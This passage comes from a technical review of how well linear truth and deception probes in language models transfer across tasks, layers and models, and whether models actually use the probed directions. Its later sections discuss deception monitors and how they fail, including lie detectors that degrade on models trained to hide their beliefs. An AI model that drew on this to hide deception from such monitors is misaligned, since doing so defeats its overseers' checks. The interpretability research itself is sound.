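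They also built three tests in which the true answer conflicts with something that often accompanies truth:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt make a false answer more probable.
- **Belief:** the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance:** only the false answer follows a formatting instruction, such as to use square brackets.

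The table shows AUROCs for detecting the true answer in Llama 3.3 70B. It covers three of the earlier probes, a chat version of another, and a new probe.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
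| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two of the probes fell below chance once the prompts matched. The drop reflects more than the loss of the prompt shortcut, because the true answer is also less probable and less compliant after the character's prompt. The score of the probe trained on replies to the same prompt hardly changed, as expected if that probe could never use the prompt as a cue.

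Nearly all the earlier probes ranked the compliance examples backwards. In that test the true answer is always the non-compliant one, so an AUROC of 0.105 for truth is also an AUROC of 0.895 for compliance. Probes trained only on honest contexts, like those in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, have the same ambiguity, and adding more examples of the same kind can't remove it.

A task-specific probe could score perfectly on the compliance test by detecting compliance and reversing the sign. A general probe that detected truth, but imperfectly, would then look worse.

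The last row shows that varied training data can remove such shortcuts. The new probe was trained on data like that of the probe above it, plus one more topic and questions that the model was told to answer wrongly. Its perfect compliance score is unsurprising because its training data contain a similar conflict. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 on the characters' answers is better evidence, because none of those characters appear in the training data. But other shortcuts probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three conflict tests but scored only 0.171 on the characters' answers with matching prompts.

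### Which gaps shortcuts can explain

The shortcut explanation is most plausible where simple cues predict the label well and differ between tasks. The first condition often holds for answers the models wrote themselves, since length and difficulty both help predict errors. This could help explain why Azizian and colleagues found a gap on such answers while Ying and colleagues found almost none on statements that were mostly supplied to the models, though the supplied statements were also easier.

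Shortcuts probably also contributed to the large rise in accuracy on summaries when Liu and colleagues added examples from the test datasets to the training data. A text-only classifier trained on the same examples would show how much of the rise could come from recognising the style of GPT-4, which wrote the false summaries.

Shortcuts in the wording can't explain the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary or most of the advantage of Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes on mathematics. Those results show that activations contain information beyond simple text cues, but measuring how much of the gap remains without shortcuts would require training both a general and a task-specific probe on balanced data.

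### Controls for a fair comparison

A comparison that separates lost shortcuts from unshared representations needs several controls:

- Balance length, subject, question type and prompt between positive and negative examples in every task, then retrain both probes.
- Label every task in the same way, and check a sample of the labels by hand.
- Train text-only classifiers on the same data as each probe, including one that uses sentence embeddings, and report their scores beside the probe's.
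- Add any measured shortcut to both probes and see whether the gap closes.
- Calculate AUROC separately for each task, and use several answers to each question so that correct and wrong answers to the same question can be compared.
- Include test examples in which the suspected shortcut and the property of interest predict opposite labels.

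## Which tasks share a direction, and how similarity is measured

Balancing shortcuts makes probe scores easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether two tasks' probes use the same signal. Researchers can check this by comparing the probes' weight vectors or by testing each probe on the other task. Azizian and colleagues did both and concluded that probes fail to transfer between tasks because their weight vectors point in different directions. Ying and colleagues argue that the usual measure of the angle between weight vectors is misleading, and that a better one predicts transfer almost perfectly.

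### The ordinary cosine

The ordinary cosine between two weight vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. In Azizian and colleagues' study, most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, but the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine above 0.7. Pairs with higher cosines tended to lose less AUROC in transfer, with a correlation of 0.59.

That correlation corresponds to an R² of 0.35, so the cosine leaves about two-thirds of the variation in the loss unexplained. No symmetric measure could explain all of it, because such a measure has the same value whichever dataset in a pair is used for training. Seven datasets give 42 combinations of a training and a test dataset but only 21 cosines.

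Azizian and colleagues use "near-orthogonal" loosely, to describe cosines below 0.5. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. In the equal-noise model with *D* = 3, a cosine of 0.5 still gives a transfer score of 0.86.

Sampling error can also produce a low cosine between two probes for the same task. Suppose two researchers each train a difference-of-averages probe on separate sets of 1,000 examples. The activations have 3,584 dimensions, equal noise and *D* = 3. Each probe scores 0.91 on new examples, but the cosine between the two weight vectors is about 0.39. Chance errors spread over thousands of dimensions account for most of each vector's length, but they lower the scores much less than they lower the cosine.

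### Weighting directions by variance

A probe's weights matter only where the activations vary. If a coordinate is almost constant, a large weight on it hardly changes the scores, so the training data barely constrain that weight. Two probes can therefore have very different weights and still rank examples the same way.

Ying and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine, which takes this variation into account:

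$$\cos_\Sigma(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\frac{\theta_A^\top\Sigma\,\theta_B}{\sqrt{\theta_A^\top\Sigma\,\theta_A}\,\sqrt{\theta_B^\top\Sigma\,\theta_B}}$$

Here *Σ* is the covariance of the test task's activations, with both classes included. Replacing *Σ* with the identity matrix gives the ordinary cosine.

For example, suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 9 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes the probes look nearly opposite, but the Mahalanobis cosine is (9 − 0.09)/(9 + 0.09) = 0.98. The first coordinate contributes a standard deviation of 3 to each probe's scores and the second only 0.3, so the two probes rank examples in almost the same order.

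The ordinary cosine can also make two probes look more similar than they are. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that, in a task about counting cities, the truth direction accounted for 1.1% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and the most variable direction perpendicular to it accounted for 42.6%. The task's own probe scored 0.82. If the two directions are uncorrelated and the second carries no information about truth, tilting the probe by 10° towards the second would lower its score to about 0.71. The ordinary cosine between the original and tilted probes would still be 0.98.

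In Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, while the ordinary cosine had an R² of 0.56. The comparable figure for the ordinary cosine from Azizian and colleagues is their R² of 0.35, not their correlation of 0.59. Most of the ordinary cosines were close to zero, even for the definitional probe that scored 0.99 on empirical statements.

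Near-zero cosines are therefore poor evidence that two probes use unrelated signals. Differences between small cosines are still informative, though, because the ordinary cosine ranked the pairs fairly well, with a squared rank correlation of 0.75.

### Why the Mahalanobis cosine fits so closely

The Mahalanobis cosine between a transferred probe and the test task's own probe is the correlation between their scores on the test data. Its numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores, and its denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations. If the task's own probe is accurate, a transferred probe whose scores closely match it must be accurate too.

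We can make this more precise. Let *δ* be the difference between the class averages in the test task. The best linear probe for that task, Fisher's discriminant, has weights proportional to *Σ*⁻¹*δ*. Substituting these for *θ*_B gives

$$\cos_\Sigma(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\frac{\operatorname{corr}(\text{score of }A,\ \text{label})}{\operatorname{corr}(\text{score of }B,\ \text{label})}$$

When the task's own probe is the best linear one, the Mahalanobis cosine equals the transferred probe's performance divided by that of the task's own probe, where performance is correlation with the label. Given this relation, the geometry largely restates the transfer results, although Ying and colleagues present it as an explanation of which probes transfer.

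The relationship is also nearly linear when performance is measured by AUROC, as the table shows for Gaussian classes with *D* = 3.

| Mahalanobis cosine | Transfer AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In a later paper on the measure, Ying and colleagues found a strong linear relationship in all eight combinations of model, layer and concept type that they tried. The relationship also held on data they built to make the probes' scores non-Gaussian. These results show that the formula is robust, but they aren't further evidence about what the tasks have in common.

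The fit may be looser on harder tasks. Every probe in the Llama-3.3-70B experiment scored above 0.95 on its own domain, so all the domains fall near the same line. In the equal-noise model, a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.5 gives a transfer score of 0.74 if the task's own probe scores 0.98, but 0.62 if it scores 0.75. Noise in the task's own probe can also lower the cosine. In the earlier example of two researchers probing the same task, the Mahalanobis cosine is about 0.67, although the two probes work equally well.

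The measure is also limited in practice because it requires a probe trained on the target task, and therefore labelled examples from that task. A researcher who has those examples can measure transfer directly. Without labelled examples of a new kind of lie, the measure can't predict whether a lie detector will work on it.

### Transfer that works in one direction

Transfer between tasks is often asymmetric. The Mahalanobis cosine has a clear advantage here, because its value depends on which task supplies *Σ* and so can differ between the two directions.

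The clearest example is the one-way transfer from MNLI to TriviaQA in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Gemma 3 27B answered a question and then judged whether its answer was correct. The probes read the activation at the line break after the answer and predicted the model's judgement, not whether the answer was actually correct. Other probes predicted whether the model's second attempt would be right. The MNLI data include only examples whose correct label is "neutral", because the model rarely revised its answers to the others.

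| Property and examples | MNLI to TriviaQA | TriviaQA's own probe | TriviaQA to MNLI | MNLI's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 0.934 | 0.986 | 0.587 | 0.868 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 0.897 | 0.958 | 0.573 | 0.813 |
| Second attempt correct, wrong answers that the model changed | 0.477 | 0.614 | 0.547 | 0.862 |

The asymmetry remains when the test includes only wrong answers, so it can't come just from the model accepting its correct answers. The last row is for a different property, with the same model, tasks and token as the other rows. Transfer there is near chance in both directions, so two tasks can share a signal for one property but not for another.

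A simple example reproduces the pattern in the first row. Suppose both tasks have a general signal, while TriviaQA also has a signal of its own along a perpendicular axis:

- In TriviaQA, the classes are 2 standard deviations apart on each axis.
- In MNLI, the classes are 1.5 standard deviations apart on the general axis. They don't differ on the other axis, where the noise has a standard deviation of 4.

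The MNLI probe uses only the general axis and scores 0.92 on TriviaQA, where the best probe scores 0.98. The TriviaQA probe uses both axes equally. On MNLI it picks up a lot of irrelevant variation and scores 0.60, compared with 0.86 for MNLI's own probe.

The ordinary cosine between these two probes is 0.71 in both directions, while the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.87 on TriviaQA and 0.30 on MNLI. A symmetric measure gives only one number, so it can't accurately describe both results.

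The same paper reports a cosine of 0.007 between the TriviaQA verdict probe and a probe for whether the model knows the answer, and concludes that the two signals are geometrically independent. The real MNLI probe weakens this inference because it transferred well despite its low ordinary cosine with the TriviaQA probe. The verdict signal still helped predict the model's later revisions after the researchers controlled for the knowledge signal, which is a better argument that the two signals are separate.

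### Early and middle layers

Transfer can also depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, these probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they almost always ranked true negated statements below false ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

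The paper then measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along the general truth direction and the polarity-dependent one, which Bürger and colleagues had used together to explain failures on negation. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of this variation and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more.

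The paper concludes that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark's plots support this because they showed a similar change across layers.

Each probe scored nearly perfectly on its own task at both layer 5 and layer 15, so a researcher who chose the layer by that score could easily miss the difference. At layer 5, a general probe would have to compromise between two opposed directions, whereas at layer 15 it could use one direction that works for both datasets. The same two datasets could therefore show a gap at one layer and none at another.

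Different tasks also become easy to probe at different depths. Probes for simple factual statements reached nearly full accuracy in early to middle layers, while those for arithmetic and counting reached it in much later layers. So transfer between facts and arithmetic may fail at an early layer because the model has not yet computed whether the arithmetic is correct.

### Statements that need more steps

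The same paper varied how many steps a model needs to check a statement. On statements about five cities, the two-city probe described earlier scored 0.57 and the five-city probe scored 0.82, so the two-city probe had only about a fifth of the five-city probe's advantage over guessing.

Both kinds of statement have the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", so neither subject nor basic format explains the failure. But with only two cities, the model can check each one separately without counting. Intermediate versions suggest that counting matters. The task-specific score fell from nearly 1 to about 0.8 once the list had three cities, and fell little further with four or five. If length were the main cause, we would expect a steadier decline.

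The results for arithmetic are harder to interpret. With one prompt, the probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on new equations of the same kind, which is little better than guessing. Poor transfer from two-operation equations therefore doesn't show that the signal for three-operation equations lies in a different direction.

The paper found the same difficulty with counting in four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. However, probes trained on harder tasks can still transfer to other tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on single-operation equations averaged 0.96 on three kinds of factual statement about cities. This transfer would be surprising if models represented correctness separately for facts and arithmetic. It resembles the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary that Marks and Tegmark found.

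### The same statements under a different prompt

Changing only the prompt can also change a probe's direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple factual statements, probes trained with and without the question were almost orthogonal by the ordinary cosine. Probes trained with differently worded questions were closely aligned with each other.

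Here too, the ordinary cosine exaggerates how different the probes are, because they transfer better than it suggests. On prompts with the question, bare-statement probes for simple factual statements did much worse only at certain layers. Probes for counting did worse more consistently, and those for arithmetic declined without collapsing.

Control prompts help identify the cause. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Removing the word "Answer" produced directions similar to those for bare statements, even though the question remained. An irrelevant opening sentence followed by "Answer:" also changed the directions, though less than a question about correctness did.

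A bare statement gives the model nothing to answer, but at "Answer:" it may be preparing its reply, so a probe there could detect the coming "yes" or "no". This would also explain why adding a question improved some kinds of transfer. The probe for two-operation equations transferred weakly to simple factual statements without a question, but averaged 0.96 with one. The prompt may have made the model apply a common notion of truth, or it may have given the tasks a common reply for the probe to detect.

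### Different models on the same datasets

Two models can give opposite results on the same datasets. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained separate probes on three sets of factual questions: PopQA, TriviaQA and a new set, ConfabQA. The probes read the last token of the question and predicted whether the model's answer would be correct. Kazei then tested each probe on the other two datasets without refitting.

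A probe's margin is its accuracy minus the baseline accuracy from always guessing the more common label. In Llama 3.2 3B, the margin averaged 18.9 percentage points within datasets and 15.2 in transfer, so the transfer margin was about 81% as large. The ratio was −54% for Gemma 2 2B and −14% for Qwen3-1.7B, so their transferred probes did worse than the baseline on average.

A negative margin may come from a badly placed threshold rather than a failed direction, because Kazei measured accuracy with the threshold from the training dataset. The Qwen figure also means little because Qwen's probes barely beat guessing the majority class even on the datasets they were trained on.

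Size is unlikely to explain Llama's advantage. On PopQA, the probe beat the best classifier based on the question alone by 4.4 points for the smaller Qwen model, 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, and 24.9 for Llama. Kazei favors post-training as the explanation. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

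Refusals might also explain why probes transfer well between sets of factual questions, since a probe could be detecting that the model is about to refuse. Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions and the smaller Qwen model refused 1.7%, and a refusal counts as an incorrect answer. When Kazei removed refusals, about 83% of Llama's advantage over the question-only classifiers remained. But that test used probes trained and tested on the same dataset, so it doesn't show how much of the transfer depends on refusals.

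These results, and Ying and colleagues' finding that post-training changed how well probes transferred to sycophantic lying, suggest that whether tasks share a direction depends on how the model was trained. Two tasks that share a direction in one model may not share one in another.

### Two mathematics datasets

In mathematics, probes transferred in both directions between school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (OlympiadBench). In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict during a solution whether the final answer would be correct, so that the model could stop working on unpromising attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini both solved 87–88% of the school problems, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 43% of the competition problems and Phi-3-mini only 16%.

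The main measure was accuracy on the problems the model didn't abandon. When the probe made the models abandon 90% of the competition problems, accuracy on the rest rose to 91% for Qwen and 64% for Phi-3. A probe trained on the school problems did almost as well on the competition problems. Transfer from competition to school problems was slightly worse but still beat every baseline.

Davidov and colleagues conclude that their probe appears to detect general features of the activations rather than cues specific to one dataset. The probe is a small neural network, so the result doesn't show that the datasets share a single direction. The measure also compares attempts at different problems, so the probe could be detecting problem difficulty, as with Bulut's probes for mathematics.

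The result also differs from the failures on longer equations and lists. A model that writes out its working can process one step at a time, and the probe's inputs include activations from throughout the solution. In the other experiments, the model had to check the whole statement by the final token. Problems of very different difficulty may therefore give a probe more similar inputs when the model shows its work.

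### Language proficiency across nine corpora

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, predicted a very different property, the proficiency of language learners, from their essays. They used nine corpora in seven languages and activations from seven embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. They scored five kinds of linear and non-linear probe by weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the official proficiency levels and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

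| Test essays | Probes | Classifier using only text, sentence and word length |
|---|---|---|
| From corpora used in training | 0.587 | 0.446 |
| From a corpus left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 |

On unseen corpora, the probes lost most of their advantage over the length-based classifier. This happened with every kind of probe and every model size, so a lack of probe capacity is unlikely to be the cause. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned features of particular corpora, such as language and essay topic.

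Differences between the labels may matter just as much. Some corpora take the proficiency level from an examination, some from several raters, and one from the course the learner was taking. If "intermediate" means something different in each corpus, agreement would fall even with a perfect representation of proficiency. Weighted kappa also falls when a probe ranks the essays correctly but places them all one level too high.

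The existing data could partly separate these causes. Three of the corpora, in Czech, German and Italian, come from one project and use standardised tests. Two others are both in Portuguese but assign levels differently. Better transfer among the first three would suggest that labelling matters more than language, and better transfer between the Portuguese corpora would suggest the opposite. A difference in language doesn't always prevent transfer, since Chi and colleagues' probes for sentence structure worked fairly well on languages left out of training.

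### Regularities across the studies

The most consistent finding is that a probe's score on its own task is a poor predictor of whether it will transfer. Early-layer probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements, but their predictions were reversed on negated ones. Gemma 2 2B's probes beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label on their own datasets, but fell below it on others. The TriviaQA verdict probe was nearly perfect on TriviaQA but close to chance on MNLI.

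Probes often transfer better between tasks that require similar skills, as with the factual questions in Azizian and colleagues' study and the two mathematics datasets. But similar skills don't guarantee transfer, which failed among three sets of factual questions in two of the models Kazei tested. Transfer can also occur between tasks that require different skills, since the single-operation arithmetic probe worked on statements about cities.

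Difficulty has no consistent effect on which way probes transfer. Probes for easy statements failed on harder counting tasks, but the probe trained on school mathematics worked well on competition problems. Transfer seems to suffer when the model has to check the answer by a different process, although researchers have mostly inferred those processes from the tasks rather than observed them.

Given these results, a claim that tasks share a direction is incomplete unless it specifies the model, layer, prompt, property and the task used to train the probe. Much of the disagreement about shared directions may come from studies that differ in several of these at once.

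### Separating similar tasks from similar formats

Tasks that seem alike often also have similar formats. TriviaQA and Natural Questions both ask short questions with short answers, while mathematics problems usually have long solutions. A probe might transfer between two datasets because the model represents correctness the same way in both, or because the probe responds to their shared format. Kazei cites a case in which probes meant to detect a model's mode of reasoning detected the task's format instead.

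An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by putting every task in every format. For example, trivia and arithmetic could each appear as bare statements, multiple-choice questions and free-response questions. The researcher would train a probe on each combination and test it on all the others. The table shows the results expected under three explanations.

| Test data compared with training data | One truth signal for all tasks | A separate signal for each task | A signal tied to the format |
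|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, different format | High | High | Low |
| Different task, same format | High | Low | High |
| Different task, different format | High | Low | Low |

Most transfer studies change the task and keep the format roughly constant, so they can't distinguish the first explanation from the third. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* made the comparisons in the first two rows, but the comparison in the last row is the most useful for showing a signal that depends on neither task nor format.

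The researcher would need to match difficulty across the combinations, preferably by choosing questions so that each combination's own probe scores about the same. Otherwise, a hard format could look like a separate representation. The researcher should also take wrong answers from the same source in every format and test the probe at several layers and tokens. Splitting each dataset in half, as in the controls suggested earlier, would provide a baseline.

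Real results would probably fall between these patterns. With several tasks and formats, the researcher could estimate how much transfer falls on average when only the task changes, when only the format changes and when both change. Reporting each direction of transfer separately would reveal cases where transfer works only one way, which averages could hide.

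## Whether the model uses the direction that a general probe finds

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from reading activations without changing them. This evidence bears on shared encoding, meaning that one direction separates positive from negative examples in several tasks. Shared use is the stronger claim that the model's later computation relies on that direction to produce its behaviour in those tasks.

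A probe's score can't establish that a model uses the same direction across tasks. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives an example in which a model stores the same yes-or-no fact in two coordinates and a probe reads the first. The probe is equally accurate whether the model's later layers use the first coordinate or the second. To find out which one they use, a researcher has to change the first coordinate while the model runs and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

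Real models can encode information without using it. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave Gemma 3 models prompts with several worked examples of a task, such as finding antonyms. Linear decoders could identify the task from activations throughout the prompt. The researchers then copied single activations into prompts that contained no examples. Copying the activation at the colon just before the answer usually made the model perform the task, but copying those at most other formatting tokens did not reliably do so. Li and colleagues call the signal that persists through the prompt "inert", which may be too strong, because a signal that has no effect alone can still matter in combination with others.

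*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that a probe can tell from a model's activations which of two things causes the other, even though the model's yes-or-no answers don't reflect this.

### Removing information and measuring behaviour

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a method for testing use by removal. To find out whether a model uses syntax to predict the next word, for example, a researcher asks four questions, which *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out:

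1. Do the activations contain syntactic information?
2. Does the model predict words less well once that information is gone?
3. Does the loss exceed the loss from removing an equal amount of random information?
4. Does adding the correct syntactic labels back restore most of the performance?

*Amnesic Probing* removed linguistic properties from a model's representations and measured how much this hurt word prediction. The harm had no significant correlation with how accurately a probe predicted each property (*p* = 0.87), so high probe accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses a property.

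The test works only if removing the direction also removes the information, and removing one direction is often not enough, as with INLP. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a newly trained probe was about as accurate as the original in nearly every case.

A model may use information even if removing one direction barely lowers its accuracy. On two of the tasks, removing one direction lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then ran INLP until linear probes failed or 100 directions were gone, and the models lost 78–98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model type. Removing random subspaces of the same size lowered that accuracy by at most 4%.

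*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared removing probe directions with removing random ones and concluded that the model doesn't depend on the probe directions more than on random ones. The model could still depend on the same information stored elsewhere, so a null result from removing single directions doesn't rule out that the model uses that information.

One of Jiang's own models gives a more convincing null result. Removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's performance almost to chance, but the model still solved the task. The model evidently didn't depend on the information being in any linear form at that layer.

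### Steering with general and task-specific directions

Ying and colleagues tested use by adding directions instead of removing them. They took one general and 14 domain-specific directions from their stratified INLP procedure and added each, multiplied by −2, to part of the output of layer 15 in Llama-8B. Their test set was 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer *a*⁺ with a wrong answer *a*⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

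$$\text{diff}(q)=\log P(a^+\mid q)-\log P(a^-\mid q)$$

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model uses most of the domain-specific directions, but that the general direction may play no part in making its answers truthful.

Both effects are small. If the model gives the correct answer four times the probability of the wrong one, a change of +0.05 raises the ratio to about 4.2 and a change of −0.07 lowers it to about 3.7. The effects were larger where the model was most confident in the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11), and close to zero where it favoured the wrong answer. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that steering changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. They also compared the directions with one another rather than with random vectors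 of the same length, so it's unclear how much of a 0.05 change is specific to truth.

One explanation they offer for the general direction's failure is that SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, which most of the domain-specific directions were trained on, while the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The sycophancy direction lowered the difference even more than the general one did, which supports this explanation. A test set of sycophantic answers might favour different directions.

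The other explanation, suggested earlier, is that the general direction is only a sum of directions that the model uses separately. However, the general direction did affect the answers. It made both the correct and the wrong answer more probable, but it raised the probability of the wrong answer more. The effective domain-specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less probable.

A probe's direction can also steer badly because some of its weights serve to cancel noise. Suppose true statements differ from false ones only in the first of two coordinates, and the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.8. The best probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of the second coordinate cancels some of the noise in the first. But when a statement's truth changes, the activation moves along (1, 0). Adding the probe's weight vector to the activation also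 lowers the second coordinate, which may affect something unrelated to truth. A probe trained on more varied data may have more such noise to cancel, so a general direction could steer worse than a specific one even if the model uses the signal that the general probe detects.

Other researchers have had much more success with a single direction. The July 2026 forum post *restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* derived one from Llama-3.3-70B's responses to 50 scenarios, each run with both an honest and a malicious system prompt. The table shows its effect in four other settings. Of the two steering methods, one moves dishonest-looking activations to a fixed target, and the other reflects them across the probe's decision boundary.

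| Setting and measure | No steering | Fixed target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us, win rate against steered impostors | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Models trained to hide a behaviour, discovery rate | 42–44% | 83–91% across both methods | |
| Model trained on risky financial advice, MASK honesty score | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

The fixed-target method damaged the model's general abilities. On ordinary requests, the steered model's responses won only about 9% of comparisons with unsteered ones, where 50% would be parity. An impostor impaired in this way might lose at Among Us for reasons other than honesty. The reflection method provides better evidence because it had large effects even though the responses it produced won about 42% of those comparisons.

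This direction can clearly influence honesty in several settings. But it came from instructions to behave well or badly, so it may represent a tendency to be candid rather than the truth of a statement. Adding a direction also shows only that it can change behaviour, and a different mechanism might determine whether the model lies when it isn't steered.

### One vector with several unrelated effects

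A single direction may steer a model towards many tasks without those tasks sharing a concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to find a vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. For example, the vector might make responses negative in sentiment at one strength and produce a different behaviour instead at another. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer the model towards their own task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated third task.

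These results contradict the common assumptions that a larger multiple of a vector represents more of the same feature and that adding two vectors combines their features. If neither assumption holds in general, a researcher can't infer a common concept just because the same direction affects behaviour in several tasks, since the later layers might respond to it differently in each one.

The second result also complicates Ying and colleagues' comparison. If their general direction is a sum of domain-specific directions, its effect could differ from the average of those directions' individual effects, even if the model uses all of them. Ying and colleagues also used only one strength, and the same direction might have had a different effect at another.

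One objection is that Hewitt searched for vectors with these odd properties, and that such vectors are less natural than, say, differences between average activations. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are also odd, that vectors found by gradient descent steer models better, and that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it. This is a fair reply to the claim that directions always behave linearly. But although the experiments show that such vectors exist, they don't show that a typical probe direction is one of them, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

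In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla studied more ordinary steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that breaks each activation into a few of many thousands of learned features. The intended concept's feature was among a steering vector's top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. This suggests that a vector can produce a behaviour without representing the matching concept, although the autoencoder's features may be a poor guide to the model's concepts.

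### Removing truth directions from running models

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) tested whether truth directions explain how role-play changes a model's answers. When told to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models called 41–89% of falsehoods from that period true, compared with 3–6% without the persona. The truth probes' scores shifted the same way.

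Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0–13%. For example, if the persona raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would leave that share at about 57%. If the persona worked by changing the truth signal, removing that signal should have undone most of the effect. A probe at the position of the answer correlated with the model's answers at 0.82–0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1–18% of the effect.

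Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism. The experiment is good evidence that a probe's direction can correlate strongly with behaviour without causing it. Jiang's objection makes it harder to say whether the models ignored truth information altogether. If a new probe could still separate true from false statements after the removal, the models might have been using the truth information that remained.

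In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively. Removing Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction at layer 20 changed 18.1% of the answers. Removing 16 random sparse-autoencoder features changed 0.7%, but this is a weak control because most such features are inactive on any given text, so removing them does nothing.

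In the same study, removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the truth direction changed 6.8% of answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both alignment and estimated influence on the answer changed 12.1%. So even when the model depends on a direction, the features that contribute most to the probe's weights may not be the ones that most affect the model's answers.

In a test on 800 statements, removing the second group of features changed 86 of 710 "True" answers to "False", but only 4 of 90 "False" answers to "True". Tiwari and colleagues infer that the features provide evidence for "True". But the features might instead just make the word "True" more likely, whatever the question. Asking the model whether each statement is false would help separate these possibilities, because the same judgement would then require the opposite answer.

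The two studies are compatible, because a truth direction can affect some answers even if a persona doesn't affect answers through that direction. Both studies used factual statements, so neither shows whether a model uses one direction for tasks as different as trivia and arithmetic.

### Monitoring with a signal the model doesn't use

Whether the model uses a direction may not matter for some purposes, such as monitoring. A monitor only has to tell honest from deceptive output, and a signal that accompanies deception can do that even if it has no effect on the model's behaviour. Ying and colleagues accordingly suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

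A monitor for deception keeps working only if the signal it reads still accompanies deception when the model or the situation changes. Further training could alter a signal the model doesn't use without changing the deceptive behaviour. If the model needs the signal to deceive, it could lose the signal and still deceive only if training replaced it with something else. So if the model uses the signal, that is one reason to expect the monitor to keep working, though not a guarantee.

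*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows that monitors can fail after training. Among 31 models prompted to lie, lie detectors generally worked better on the more capable ones. But detectors based on activations did much worse on 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide their beliefs. The experiment didn't measure whether the models used the signals that the detectors read, so it can't show whether unused signals are especially fragile. The honesty direction described above is more encouraging, since it still steered models after further training.

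### An experiment to test shared use

A researcher could test directly whether the model uses the same direction across tasks by removing the general direction alone, then each task-specific direction alone, and measuring behaviour on every task after each removal. Removing random directions of equal size would provide the baseline.

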